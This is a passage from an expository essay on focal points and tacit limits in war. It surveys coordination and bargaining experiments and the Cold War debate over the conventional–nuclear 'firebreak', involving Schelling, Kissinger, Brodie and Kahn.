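Simple limits also help governments control their own commanders, as in Schelling's example of the pilot and the shoreline. A government worried about control would want a simple rule even if the enemy could not observe it or showed no restraint in return. Internal records may show whether officials chose a limit because they feared disobedience and accidents or because of what they thought the enemy would infer. If control is the reason for simple limits, better communications with the front should permit more complicated ones.

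A third advantage concerns reputation. Myerson argues that a government can commit itself to a threat or promise only if its adversaries understand the terms well enough to judge whether it has kept them. If the terms are vague, the government will be tempted to deny that they apply whenever keeping them becomes burdensome. It may also react strongly to a tiny violation of a border because it fears that a weak response would lead others to expect much larger concessions.

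This explains why limits should be exact, but not why they should be conspicuous. A government could announce that it will fight if enemy troops come within 17 kilometers of a town, and everyone could check whether it kept its word. In Schelling's theory, nobody would find the 17-kilometer line without an announcement. Reputation also depends on shared expectations because others have to agree on what the reputation is for. Myerson's example is the ancient Athenian demand that the island of Melos submit. Athens might have had a reputation for ruling every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionian Greeks had settled. The Melians, who were Dorians, argued for the second interpretation. The Athenians destroyed Melos because they believed the other islands would judge them by the first and revolt if they spared Melos.

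"No gas" is conspicuous, but it is also easy to see, easy to order and easy to stake a reputation on, so its success doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A better test would compare places with one suitable line to places with several. Two similar rivers a few miles apart are each as visible as a single river, and as easy to name in an order or a threat. If those advantages are enough, limits should hold about as often with two rivers as with one. If the two sides also have to converge on the same line, limits should fail more often with two rivers, as they do in the model.

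Researchers can also look for cues that change expectations but nothing else. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish focal points that come from the payoffs, such as an equal split, from those that come from labels, such as "heads". People may choose an equal split because they like equality, but a liking for heads is a much less plausible reason to choose "heads". The closest equivalent to a label in war is an old provincial boundary with no military or administrative value. If armies stop at such boundaries more often than at similar ground nearby, converging expectations are a more likely explanation than the quality of the position.

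### Naming the focal point afterwards

Critics can object that the theory explains every outcome too easily, since wherever a war stops, whether at a river or a road, that place can be called the focal point. Schelling's own tied ballot shows how serious this problem is, because he noticed the cue only after people had used it. The later theories do not remove the problem. Bardsley and Ule point out that variable frame theory and team reasoning both rely on how players redescribe their options, which nobody observes, and that researchers have interpreted essentially the same behavior as evidence for different theories.

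The best reply is to measure salience separately from the choices it is meant to explain. Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave their lists of names to several groups of students. Some picked a name and then guessed what another person had picked, which measured what came to mind. Others had to find the name that another student thought was different from the rest. Neither group played the coordination game. When the names were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, 92% of those looking for the odd one out chose Shanghai, but only 38% of those trying to coordinate did, and the coordinators matched no more often than they would have by chance. The theory that people will coordinate on whatever is distinct therefore failed the test, and because distinctness had been measured separately, its supporters could not have explained the result away by redefining "distinct".

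For wars, a researcher could list the candidate lines from maps and treaties that predate the fighting, including lines nobody used, and ask people who do not know the outcome to rank them. This is difficult because students may not notice what a general staff would, and because in well-known cases the outcome has itself made a line salient. Anyone asked today for the obvious place to divide Korea, for example, is likely to name the 38th parallel.

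## Laboratory tests of focal points and thresholds

Unlike historians studying a past war, experimenters can add or remove a cue, change what each player stands to win, and count how often strangers reach the same answer. Their results support Schelling most clearly when the players want the same thing. When the players prefer different outcomes, as enemies do, a cue helps less, and even a small disagreement can make them much less likely to coordinate.

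### Players with the same interests

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden turned Schelling's informal problems into controlled experiments in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They compared what people pick when nothing depends on it with what they pick when they are trying to match each other's answers. If people matched only because they had similar tastes, the two sets of answers would look alike. Isoni and colleagues reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that players easily find focal points in games of this kind.

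People do not all find focal points in the same way. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe two of the lists that Bardsley and colleagues used in 2010. Dutch participants tried to match each other's choice from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that somebody with a free choice would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they had to match, presumably because it was the only city that was not a capital. English participants chose from Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. They ignored Calais, the odd one out, and 61% chose Paris, not many more than the 51% who guessed that others would pick it. Either rule can work if both players use it, but a player looking for the odd one out will not match one looking for the most famous city.

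### Ten cents of disagreement

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players each choose X or Y. When matching on either letter paid both players $5, 76% chose X. Two players drawn at random would therefore match 64% of the time (58% on X and 6% on Y).

The experimenters then gave the players slightly different interests. Matching on one letter paid the first player $5.10 and the second $5, and matching on the other letter reversed the prizes. This is Schelling's heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes, except that the prizes differ by ten cents instead of a dollar. The chance of matching fell to 38%. The table also shows the results for larger differences, as Isoni and colleagues report them.

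| Prizes for a match | Players who chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

In every version with a conflict, the players matched less than half the time, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins. When the difference was ten cents, most people in both roles chose the letter that paid them less. When it was $1 or $5, most chose the letter that paid them more. Level-k theory can account for both patterns, because a player who expects the other to choose the higher payoff may give way if it costs only ten cents. But players fail to match when both give way, just as they do when both hold out. Two governments that each tried to observe the other's preferred limit would have the same problem.

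Schelling had expected the need for agreement to override a disagreement about terms. It did not for these players, although each stood to lose $5 by failing to agree and only ten cents was in dispute.

When players' interests conflict, cues that single out one of the players seem to work better than cues that single out one of the options. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) used a game in which one outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other outcome gave the reverse. In Isoni and colleagues' summary, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time without a cue and 62% of the time when the first player chose earlier, even though the second player could not see the choice. Choosing earlier gave the first player no power, only a reason for both players to expect the same person to get more. In a separate version where the first player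 could send a non-binding message, pairs reached that player's preferred outcome 96% of the time.

This result is encouraging for governments that hope the enemy will follow a limit they announce. However, only one player in the game could send a message, whereas both sides in a war can announce limits, and those limits may differ. A cue about the players can also make coordination harder. Håkan Holm (2000) found that Swedish students of both sexes held out for their own preferred outcome more often when they knew they were playing a woman. This made it easier for a man and a woman to coordinate and harder for two women.

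### Claims on a bargaining table

Choosing between X and Y is an odd model of a territorial dispute because the players succeed by choosing the same thing, while rivals over territory avoid a fight by taking different things. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues designed a game in which players need to take different things in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013). The players see a nine-by-nine grid with their bases on opposite sides and discs worth various sums of money scattered between them. Each player separately claims one or more discs. They keep what they claimed unless their claims overlap on even one disc, in which case neither gets anything.

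The simplest games have two discs. In some, each base has one disc closer to it, which suggests that each player should take the closer disc. In others, both discs are equally far from the two bases, so the players cannot use this rule. Distance never affects the payoffs. The table gives the players' expected winnings as a percentage of the money available, with and without the distance cue.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far | Gain from the cue |
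|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 points |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 points |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 points |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 points |

When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of the players on each side claimed the near disc, including those for whom it was worth less. Nearness therefore helped despite a conflict of interest, whereas X had not. This may be partly because nearness was a stronger cue, since it also worked better than X when the players had no conflict.

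The cue lost most of its influence as the difference between the prizes grew, and its effect was not statistically significant when the prizes were 10 and 1. A government that found either of two limits acceptable might settle on the more obvious one, but it probably would not if it expected to lose the war under that limit and win under the other.

The researchers also used tables with four or eight discs. Nearness still made agreement more likely, even though there were many more possible claims. Cautious players could leave discs near the middle unclaimed and settle for a little less money. Armies can similarly leave a strip of ground empty if both sides can tolerate the gap, an option that Schelling's map problem had ruled out.

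In all of these games, claiming more discs was risky because a single overlap left both players with nothing. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, removed this penalty. Each player kept any disc that the other had not claimed, so claiming every disc could never reduce a player's own winnings. But if both players did it, both got nothing. The experiment had 100 participants and 24 games. Between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that divided the whole sum as evenly as the discs allowed, and players claimed near discs more often than far ones.

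Many people thus held back when self-interest gave them no reason to. But if half of all players hold back, both players will do so in only a quarter of random pairs. There was also some evidence that players favored by the layout did not always take the larger share it suggested, so reluctance by either player can make a cue fail.

### Hidden stakes and unequal shares

In most of these experiments, each player knew exactly what the other stood to gain. Governments seldom do, and their uncertainty might help them agree, because people who are unsure whether their interests conflict may pay more attention to the obvious solution. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues tested this idea with 118 students in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (2017). The experiment used the same table, but a disc could now be worth £10 to one player and £11 to the other. Each student played many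 games, seeing all the values in some, only their own in others, and none in the rest.

| What the players knew | Agreement with the cue | Agreement without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both discs were worth £10 to both players | 80% | 48% |
| All the values, which put them in conflict | 58% | 47% |
| Only their own values | 52% | 48% |
| Neither player's values | 64% | 50% |

The students did worse when they knew only their own values than when they could see that they were in conflict. A player who knows that one disc is worth £11 to her has learned nothing about which disc the other player will claim. Even so, 66% of those who claimed a single disc took the one that was worth more to them. The students did better when they knew neither set of values, but not as well as when no conflict was possible. The results were similar when the difference between the prizes was much larger.

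Most governments understand their own stakes better than the enemy's, which puts them in the position of a player who sees only her own values. Uncertainty about the enemy's preferences therefore probably won't make them more willing to settle on an obvious limit.

The study also found that a cue can lead players away from a better agreement. In one game, both players could see that each valued the far disc more. Agreement was 66% when the layout gave no guidance but fell to 56% with a disc near each base, because some players chose by the layout and others by the money. A conspicuous limit may therefore cause some of the confusion itself when a less conspicuous one would be better for both sides.

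In an ordinary conflict of interest, the players disagree about which outcome is better, and one of them also ends up with less. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates these two problems. In its story, an Italian couple must meet for dinner but cannot communicate. On most nights, the wife would rather have pizza and the husband steak. On pizza night, they have to choose between two equally good pizzerias, one of which is more obvious to them because it is Italian. Neither prefers one pizzeria to the other, but the wife will have the better evening wherever they meet because she likes pizza more than the husband does.

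Players in the pizza night game agreed more often than players with a conflict of interest, even when one of them would receive £17 and the other £4. The main obstacle to agreement was disagreement about where to meet, not the unequal shares. This gives some support to Schelling's view that the disadvantaged side will accept an unfair focal point if it has no alternative. But the disadvantaged player in this game had no better outcome to hope for, unlike a commander with a second river farther forward.

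### Ninety seconds to bargain

Schelling thought that focal points would also influence people who can talk. One of his arguments was that just before a deadline, there is no time to answer an offer, so the players must choose as if they could not communicate. If both know that an obvious division would prevail at that point, neither has any reason to accept less earlier.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this by giving players 90 seconds at the bargaining table. Each player could add or withdraw claims, see the other's claims change, and tick a box to accept the current division. If their claims still overlapped when time ran out, they got nothing. Over 30 games, players tended to divide all the money, and as equally as they could, whether or not the layout suggested that division. The layout mattered mainly when an equal division was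 impossible. If the discs were worth £5 and £6, for instance, one player had to get the extra pound, and how near the discs were to each player often influenced who got it.

The cue therefore mattered less than Schelling had expected, because people who can communicate have other ways to coordinate. It is still important in disputes where no equal division exists. Two governments might quickly agree that each should keep roughly what it holds, then use an old boundary to decide who gets a particular town.

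Equality can also be a powerful focal point when players cannot talk. Isoni and colleagues describe games used by Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden (2017) in which players could match on 10 for the first player and 9 for the second, on 9 for the first and 10 for the second, or on a third outcome. When the third outcome paid 9 to each, 69% chose it, but when it paid 9 and 8, only 5.6% did. In both games the third outcome was the only one without a mirror image, so choosing it would have been much safer than gambling on one of the other two. Its uniqueness was evidently not enough to attract most players when it also looked slightly worse.

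People may disagree about what should be equal. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) had pairs of players bargain over how to divide 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ in value. Isoni and colleagues report that players who knew only their own prizes commonly split the points 50:50. When both players knew both prizes, they could also equalize their expected winnings, and they often did so by giving more points to the player with the smaller prize.

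Mehta and colleagues (1992) tested whether players would divide money equally or in proportion to what each contributed. Two players could share £10 if they held four aces between them, and each wrote down a demand without talking. When both had two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, about half of the players in each position still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded their proportional share of £2.50, but only 12% of those with three demanded theirs of £7.50. Another 24% of those with three aces demanded £6, which would succeed against a demand for £2.50 but fail against one for £5.

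### More alternatives and more famous ones

A line with many possible stopping places should be a good setting for a focal point, because the ordinary places make the special one stand out. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng tested this in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (2022), using pictures of pies. Each pie had one red slice and one, two, six or ten white slices, and two players won money if they chose the same slice. In the games with a conflict of interest, one white slice paid the same two prizes as the red slice but swapped which player got which. Any other white slices paid the same as the red.

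When the players had no conflict, their chance of matching rose from 58% with two slices to 85% with eleven. With a conflict, it rose from about 50% to between 57% and 61%, and the share who chose red rose from about 54% to between 72% and 77%. Adding ordinary places can therefore increase the share of players who choose a distinct one, so a model that treats this share as fixed understates the distinct place's advantage. The improvement did not extend to most games in which the outcomes also differed in total value or inequality.

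Those 210 students each saw pies of only one size. Another 98 students saw all four sizes, and they chose red more often in almost every game. With a conflict of ten pence and only two slices, 85% of them chose red, compared with 54% of the students who had seen only two-slice pies. The students did not learn the results of their choices until the end, so they were not copying what had worked. Most likely, they learned from the larger pies to see the red slice as a solution, and then used the same idea on the smaller pies.

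The extra white slices were all alike and easy to ignore, but famous alternatives have a different effect. Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed this with students trying to make the same choice from Tianjin, Lincoln and Washington, who mostly chose a president. The table gives the results of all eight games in their two main experiments. The first used cities and presidents, and the second used photographs of one man and three women. In each game, the players' interests did not conflict, and they received $5 if they matched. They shuffled their cards first so they could not match by choosing the first option listed.

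| Distinct option | Other options | Identified it as the odd one out | Chose it to coordinate | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Two obscure presidents | 87% | 64% | 47% |
| Shanghai | Two obscure presidents | 94% | 74% | 58% |
| Shanghai | Two famous presidents | 92% | 38% | 33% |
| Tianjin | Two famous presidents | 80% | 22% | 34% |
| Unknown man | Three unknown women | 87% | 57% | 39% |
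| Famous man | Three unknown women | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| Famous man | Three famous women | 82% | 35% | 26% |
| Unknown man | Three famous women | 75% | 25% | 24% |

Random choice would produce a match 33% of the time with three options and 25% of the time with four. Students did clearly better than this when the other options were obscure, but no better when they were famous. At least three-quarters of those who looked for the odd one out found it, so students had not overlooked it. Fame seems to have stopped them from thinking of oddness as a way to coordinate.

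Students might have chosen this way partly because they liked Lincoln and Washington more than Tianjin. In a pilot study, however, Gneezy and Rottenstreich used American Airlines, United Airlines and jetBlue, about which the typical student was neutral. When asked for the odd one out, 82% chose jetBlue, but only 20% chose it when asked to coordinate, and the rest divided equally between American and United. Governments that know of several famous lines and one less famous but unique line might divide in the same way.

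Experience helped only when the options stayed the same. In a third experiment, students played seven rounds with a different partner each time and learned after every round how the whole session had chosen. Some groups saw the same three actors in every round, Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. Their median rate of matching rose from 37% to 85%, mostly because people switched to whichever name was already popular in their session. The proportion choosing Driver, the odd one out, fell from 22% to 13%. Other groups saw a new list each round, always with one distinct option, and their rate of matching fell from 42% in the first round to 34% in the last. The students had learned to follow precedent rather than a general rule for choosing, so they had little to apply to a new set of options.

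### A danger point nobody can locate

Two adversaries who gradually increase the pressure on each other may know that too much pressure will set off a much larger war without knowing how much is too much. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a comparable problem through experiments. Each member of a group could pay toward avoiding a climate tipping point, and all of them lost money if the group paid too little. Cooperation was strong when the players knew where the tipping point was, even if they did not know how much damage crossing it would do, but collapsed when they knew only the range in which it lay.

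A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows why. Ten players each have €20. Unless they pay a total of €100, a disaster will cost each of them €15. If the other nine have paid €10 each, the last player can avoid the €15 loss by paying €10. If nobody else has paid, paying is pointless because one player cannot reach €100 alone. The players face a coordination problem with a good equilibrium and a bad one, and €10 each is an obvious focal point. It makes little difference if the disaster is equally likely to cost €10 or €20, because the expected loss is still €15.

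Now suppose that the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between €90 and €110. Within this range, each extra euro reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. This is worth 5% of €15, or €0.75, to the player who pays the euro, so each player does better by paying nothing, whatever the others do. But each euro is worth €7.50 to the group, and everyone would be better off paying €11 for complete safety than losing €15. The coordination problem has become a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but all lose when nobody cooperates. The focal point no longer helps, because a player who expects the others to pay still has no reason to pay.

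If the range is only €95 to €105, each euro reduces the risk by 10 percentage points and is worth €1.50 to the player who pays it. Cooperation is then an equilibrium again, at €10.50 each. In general, if the range is *w* euros wide, an extra euro is worth 15/*w* to the player who pays it, so cooperation can last only if *w* is less than 15. Narrowing the range from €20 to €10 would therefore allow cooperation to last, but narrowing it from €100 to €50 would not.

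Barrett and Dannenberg looked for such a dividing line in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) by varying the width of the range. Groups often avoided the tipping point when the range was narrow but almost always crossed it when the range was wide.

Two rivals can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold, relative to its size, than a large group can. If two players in the example need to pay about €20 between them, the range of possible thresholds must still be less than €15 wide, but it could run from €13 to €27. For ten players, who need to pay about €100, a range of the same width would run only from €93 to €107.

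This is a separate reason to prefer limits of kind. Both sides know that the first gas shell breaks a ban on gas, but neither knows how many air raids the other will tolerate, and one more raid may seem worth the small additional risk. The comparison with war is loose, however. A climate tipping point is the same for everyone and does not respond to threats, whereas an enemy decides when to escalate, may not have decided in advance, and can benefit from keeping the other side unsure.

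### From students to states

The prizes in these experiments were small, and larger ones might make players think harder. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen (2015) compared games with payoffs that differed by a factor of thirty. As Isoni and colleagues describe the results, larger stakes made players more likely to choose the salient option when their interests coincided, but not when they conflicted. Even the larger sums were modest. According to Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix*, people in one game, about skyscrapers in Chicago, were only asked to imagine that they were playing. No experiment can reproduce the fear of nuclear war, which may make governments far more willing to accept an obvious limit that favors the enemy.

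Students at the same university share many associations, so they may find it easier than enemy governments do to guess what a partner will notice. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) compared Americans and Indians in a game with one equal outcome and two unequal ones. Indians were more likely to follow a cue toward an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a cue toward the equal one. Two governments may therefore notice the same line but differ in how readily they accept it.

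Governments also make decisions in groups. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng (2019) had teams of two play both the X and Y games and the bargaining table. Teams chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference between the prizes was small. This suggests that experiments with individuals may underestimate how often governments choose focal options, although many cabinets are less united than two students who want the same prize.

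One-shot games leave out the history between enemies. Federica Alberti, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui (2012) kept the same pairs together for many rounds, as Gneezy and Rottenstreich recount, and told each player which of four pictures the partner had just chosen. The pictures changed every round but had features in common. Players first chose pictures they liked. Later, many pairs developed their own conventions and matched more often than chance would predict. The pictures they matched on differed from pair to pair, and neither player necessarily liked them. Long-standing adversaries may likewise develop limits that no outsider would have picked from a map. But the students could fail several times while working out a convention and lose very little each time.

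## The debate over a line between conventional and nuclear weapons

The students in these experiments followed cues they knew were arbitrary. In the 1950s and 1960s, American strategists argued over whether governments should treat the line between conventional and nuclear weapons in a similar way. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so explosive power alone was no longer a reason to rule out all nuclear weapons in a limited war.

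### "As available for use as other munitions"

The Eisenhower administration set out to remove the line. In February 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that the distinction between atomic and other weapons was false and that they should break it down. In October he said they must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". Later that month Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States, in a war, would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

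In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) traced this policy to two motives: small nuclear weapons seemed cheaper than large armies, and a threat to use them was easier to believe than a threat to destroy the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also worried that the Korean War had set a precedent for not using nuclear weapons. In December 1954 NATO let its commanders plan on using them promptly against a Soviet attack, even a conventional one.

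Eisenhower made the best-known statement of the policy in March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan's Nationalist government just off the Chinese coast. He said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) read this as more an exhortation than a decision. But he thought Dulles might have seen Quemoy as a superb opportunity. China did not invade, but if it had, the United States could have used short-range nuclear weapons defensively, against troops at sea or on beaches without civilians, and shown the world that such use was possible.

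Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, may have had the same purpose a year earlier, when they discussed using atomic bombs to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to the historian McGeorge Bundy, whom Schelling cites, they were thinking of the effect on world opinion as well as the battle. The strongest opponents of the line agreed with its defenders that the line depended on precedent, but they wanted to set a different precedent.

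Eisenhower and Dulles had given up trying to erase the line between conventional and nuclear weapons by the end of the 1950s. Tannenwald quotes Dulles telling the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local conflicts. In August 1958, Eisenhower told advisers who had praised the latest thermonuclear weapons that world opinion was more powerful than the weapons were.

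### Kissinger changes his mind

Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, made a more elaborate case for using nuclear weapons in limited wars in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He criticized plans that assumed any war would be all-out, on the grounds that the more powerful weapons become, the more reluctant governments are to use them. He thought a strategy of limited nuclear war would deter an attack more convincingly and make up for the larger armies of the Soviet Union and China.

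Supporters of this strategy expected nuclear weapons to force both sides to disperse into small, mobile units, because massed troops would be an easy target. An invader would then be unable to concentrate enough soldiers to control what it had conquered. They argued that the Soviet Union, which had needed about twenty divisions to crush the Hungarian rebellion of 1956, could not have done this while facing nuclear weapons.

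Three years later, Kissinger (1960), in *Limited War: Conventional or Nuclear?*, called for greater reliance on conventional forces, partly because there was no agreement on what a limited nuclear war was. The Air Force thought of it as control over a certain airspace, the Army wanted to hit targets that affected the ground battle, including communications centers, and the Navy wanted to eliminate ports. The services usually settled such disputes by letting each destroy whatever it considered essential, but a limited war fought that way might look just like an all-out war. Since American officers could not agree on a limit even when they could discuss it directly, they could hardly expect Soviet officers to guess it.

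Kissinger also pointed to the growth of the Soviet arsenal. In the mid-1950s nuclear material had been scarce, and he had expected the Soviet Union to use it for long-range weapons and leave its armies without any. By 1960 it had enough for both. Casualties would then be so high that the side with more replacements would have the advantage, and nuclear weapons would no longer make up for a smaller army. Arms-control negotiators had also been treating all nuclear weapons as a separate category, which made any use of them more politically damaging. Kissinger concluded that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was more familiar than any line between kinds of nuclear weapon, and therefore easier to keep.

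Kissinger did not want the United States to promise to observe the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. He argued that a promise not to use nuclear weapons first might encourage a conventional attack, and that nobody would believe it if Europe were about to fall. He also rejected a popular argument for the line, that a government would find defeat in a nuclear war harder to accept than defeat in a conventional one. He thought a government's willingness to expand a war depended more on what was at stake than on the weapons used. Gyamba (2026) recounts in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away* that, late in life, Kissinger came to see nuclear weapons as the ultimate threat and no longer as instruments of statecraft.

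### Writing down a limit

Schelling defended the line in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He accepted that a small nuclear weapon might do no more damage than artillery, but argued that limits in war do not come from weapons' effects. For example, the land just north of the Soviet border with Iran was much like the land just south of it, yet everyone expected the Soviet Union to treat a crossing as a dramatic change in the war. No law obliged it to, but if it let the first crossing pass, it would have no obvious place farther back to object.

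Schelling made the same argument about weapons. People ask why governments should ban nuclear weapons and not bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. He answered that everybody expects an army to use bows and arrows when they are useful, whereas there was already a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. The limit gets its authority from these expectations. It usually has to correspond to some real difference, or people would have nothing to fix their expectations on, but the difference does not have to be important.

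Schelling proposed an exercise to show which limits could attract such expectations. Several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, separately and without prior arrangement. The limit can cover the size of the weapons, how often and by whom they may be used, and whether cities may be targets. It can allow only defensive use, or use only after a warning. People can also write "no limits" or "no nuclear weapons". They win a prize only if they all write the same thing, regardless of how wise or humane it is. Schelling predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-none limits would find others who had written the same thing, and that the rest would find few or none.

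A calculation with invented numbers shows why he was probably right. Suppose people must answer six yes-or-no questions to specify a detailed limit, such as whether to spare cities, and 80% give the same answer to each. If the answers are independent, two people agree on any one question 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but on all six only about 10% of the time. A seventh question lowers this to about 7%. If half of all people instead write "no nuclear weapons", two people will both write it 25% of the time.

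Schelling thought the growing variety of nuclear weapons made intermediate limits harder to find. When weapons come in every size, no size stands out as the place to stop, and each new way of using them gives the two sides something else to disagree about. Supporters of limited nuclear war, by contrast, saw the new range of sizes and uses as a way to fight more selectively.

Schelling reported no results from the exercise, and he said it could not prove which limits would be stable in war. Its players want only to match each other's choices, whereas a limit of "no nuclear weapons" favored the Soviet side, because NATO expected to face larger Soviet armies. In experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, even a ten-cent conflict of interest made people much worse at matching. The exercise therefore supports the claim that a complete ban is the easiest nuclear limit to find, but not the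 claim that a government losing a conventional war would accept it.

### How to erode the line

Schelling wrote that an understanding about the line between conventional and nuclear weapons might exist between Washington and Moscow whether either wanted it or not, and that the United States could strengthen or weaken it. Talks on ending nuclear tests would strengthen it, even if they produced no agreement. To weaken it, a government could use nuclear explosives to move earth on construction projects, especially in poor countries, or set off real nuclear explosions to train friendly troops to survive them.

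Schelling thought a government that planned to use nuclear weapons in limited wars had a duty of sorts to weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons in advance. If the enemy still took the distinction seriously when the government crossed it, the enemy might conclude that the government had abandoned all limits. Weakening the distinction would make the first use less shocking and the war easier to contain.

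Schelling doubted that a government could use nuclear weapons when convenient in one war and still count on the old restraint in later wars. He also expected the first use to change what the war was about. If the United States used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, the precedent would matter more than the island. China or the Soviet Union might reply with a nuclear weapon, even if this did nothing to help the invasion, to avoid accepting an inferior role in future wars.

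Arms controllers later used his argument about construction in reverse, to oppose "peaceful nuclear explosions" for digging canals and harbors. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture that the decisive objection was that these would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s, American experts dismissed without discussion a proposal to generate clean electricity from tiny underground explosions. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill by radiation with less damage to buildings, feared that its apparent usefulness would tempt governments to cross the line.

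### The firebreak and Brodie's objection

The Kennedy administration moved American policy toward Schelling's position. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began urging NATO to build up its conventional forces so that it would depend less on nuclear ones. Alain Enthoven, an economist in McNamara's Pentagon, explained the reasoning in a speech in Los Angeles in February 1963. He called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a "firebreak", after the strips that foresters clear to stop fires from spreading.

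President Lyndon Johnson stated the idea plainly during the 1964 election campaign. *Nuclear Arms* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, had suggested letting NATO commanders decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit*, answered that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He said that no nation had used one against another for "19 peril-filled years" and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought the number of years mattered most, because Johnson was treating past restraint as an investment that grew more valuable with time. Johnson also gave the more ordinary reason that nobody could know where the blows and counterblows would end.

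The most thorough critic of the firebreak was Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, published as a book the next year, Brodie (1965) agreed that most of the world would insist on the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons and that calling the atomic bomb just another weapon was foolish. But he disputed that the United States should promote the distinction and rely on it to keep wars limited.

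Brodie's main objection was that the theory relied on a barrier instead of considering what the enemy wanted and feared. Its supporters said that limits on the size of nuclear weapons would fail because the enemy might mistake or exaggerate a bomb's size. Brodie replied that they never asked whether the enemy would want to use a larger one. A government that dreads nuclear war has good reason to stop after the first small explosion, so using or threatening to use a nuclear weapon might end a war instead of enlarging it. The firebreak could also make conventional war more likely, since two sides that trusted it might fight harder with conventional weapons.

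Brodie thought the United States had been lucky that Soviet leaders did not believe in the firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 they had retreated quickly, apparently because any fighting with Americans seemed too dangerous. They had also stayed quiet around Berlin, where their conventional forces were stronger. In Korea, by contrast, China had watched the Americans fight for months without nuclear weapons before it intervened. He suggested that this might have influenced China's decision, but he offered no evidence.

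Schelling later replied to this view by pointing to Soviet spending. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet their government bought expensive aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there. Schelling argued that these aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear, and he called the buildup on both sides an unacknowledged form of arms control. The aircraft are better evidence of Soviet beliefs than the official statements, though they could also have served in wars outside Europe. The purchases show that Soviet leaders thought a conventional war was possible, but not that they felt bound to keep it conventional.

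Brodie was less persuasive about Vietnam. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie's Weakest Book* (2012) quotes his suggestion that the early use of special nuclear weapons might have helped defeat the Viet Cong without large American ground forces. Guerrillas who lived among civilians offered few suitable targets, and his theory of escalation was about enemies who feared a larger war more than they wanted to win the current one.

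### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist who had also worked at RAND, rejected the idea that the firebreak was the only important line. In *On Escalation* (1965) he described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a staged crisis at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. He did not expect a real conflict to climb one rung at a time, since governments could skip rungs, stop or come back down. He grouped the rungs into seven stages, separated by six thresholds where he expected the conflict to change sharply in character.

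| Threshold | Between rungs | What begins above it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | 3 and 4 | Open confrontation, shows of force and mobilization |
| Nuclear war is unthinkable | 9 and 10 | Crises in which people start to believe that nuclear war could happen |
| No nuclear use | 20 and 21 | Local nuclear war |
| Central sanctuary | 25 and 26 | Attacks on the superpowers' own territory |
| Central war | 31 and 32 | General war against military forces |
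| City targeting | 38 and 39 | Attacks aimed at cities |

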